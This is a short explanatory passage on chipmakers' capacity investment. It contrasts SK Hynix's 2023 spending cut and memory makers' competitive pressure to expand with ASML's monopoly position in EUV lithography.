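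High profits help fund capacity mainly when companies can't easily borrow. SK Hynix cut its investment by about half in 2023 after memory prices collapsed, so larger cash reserves might have prevented some of today's shortage. But even a company with plenty of cash builds a factory only if it expects to sell the output profitably. Memory makers have a strong reason to expand during a boom, because rivals will take the sales if they don't. ASML has no rival in EUV, so its customers depend more on its willingness to expand, and on whether it earns more by selling additional machines than by keeping them scarce.
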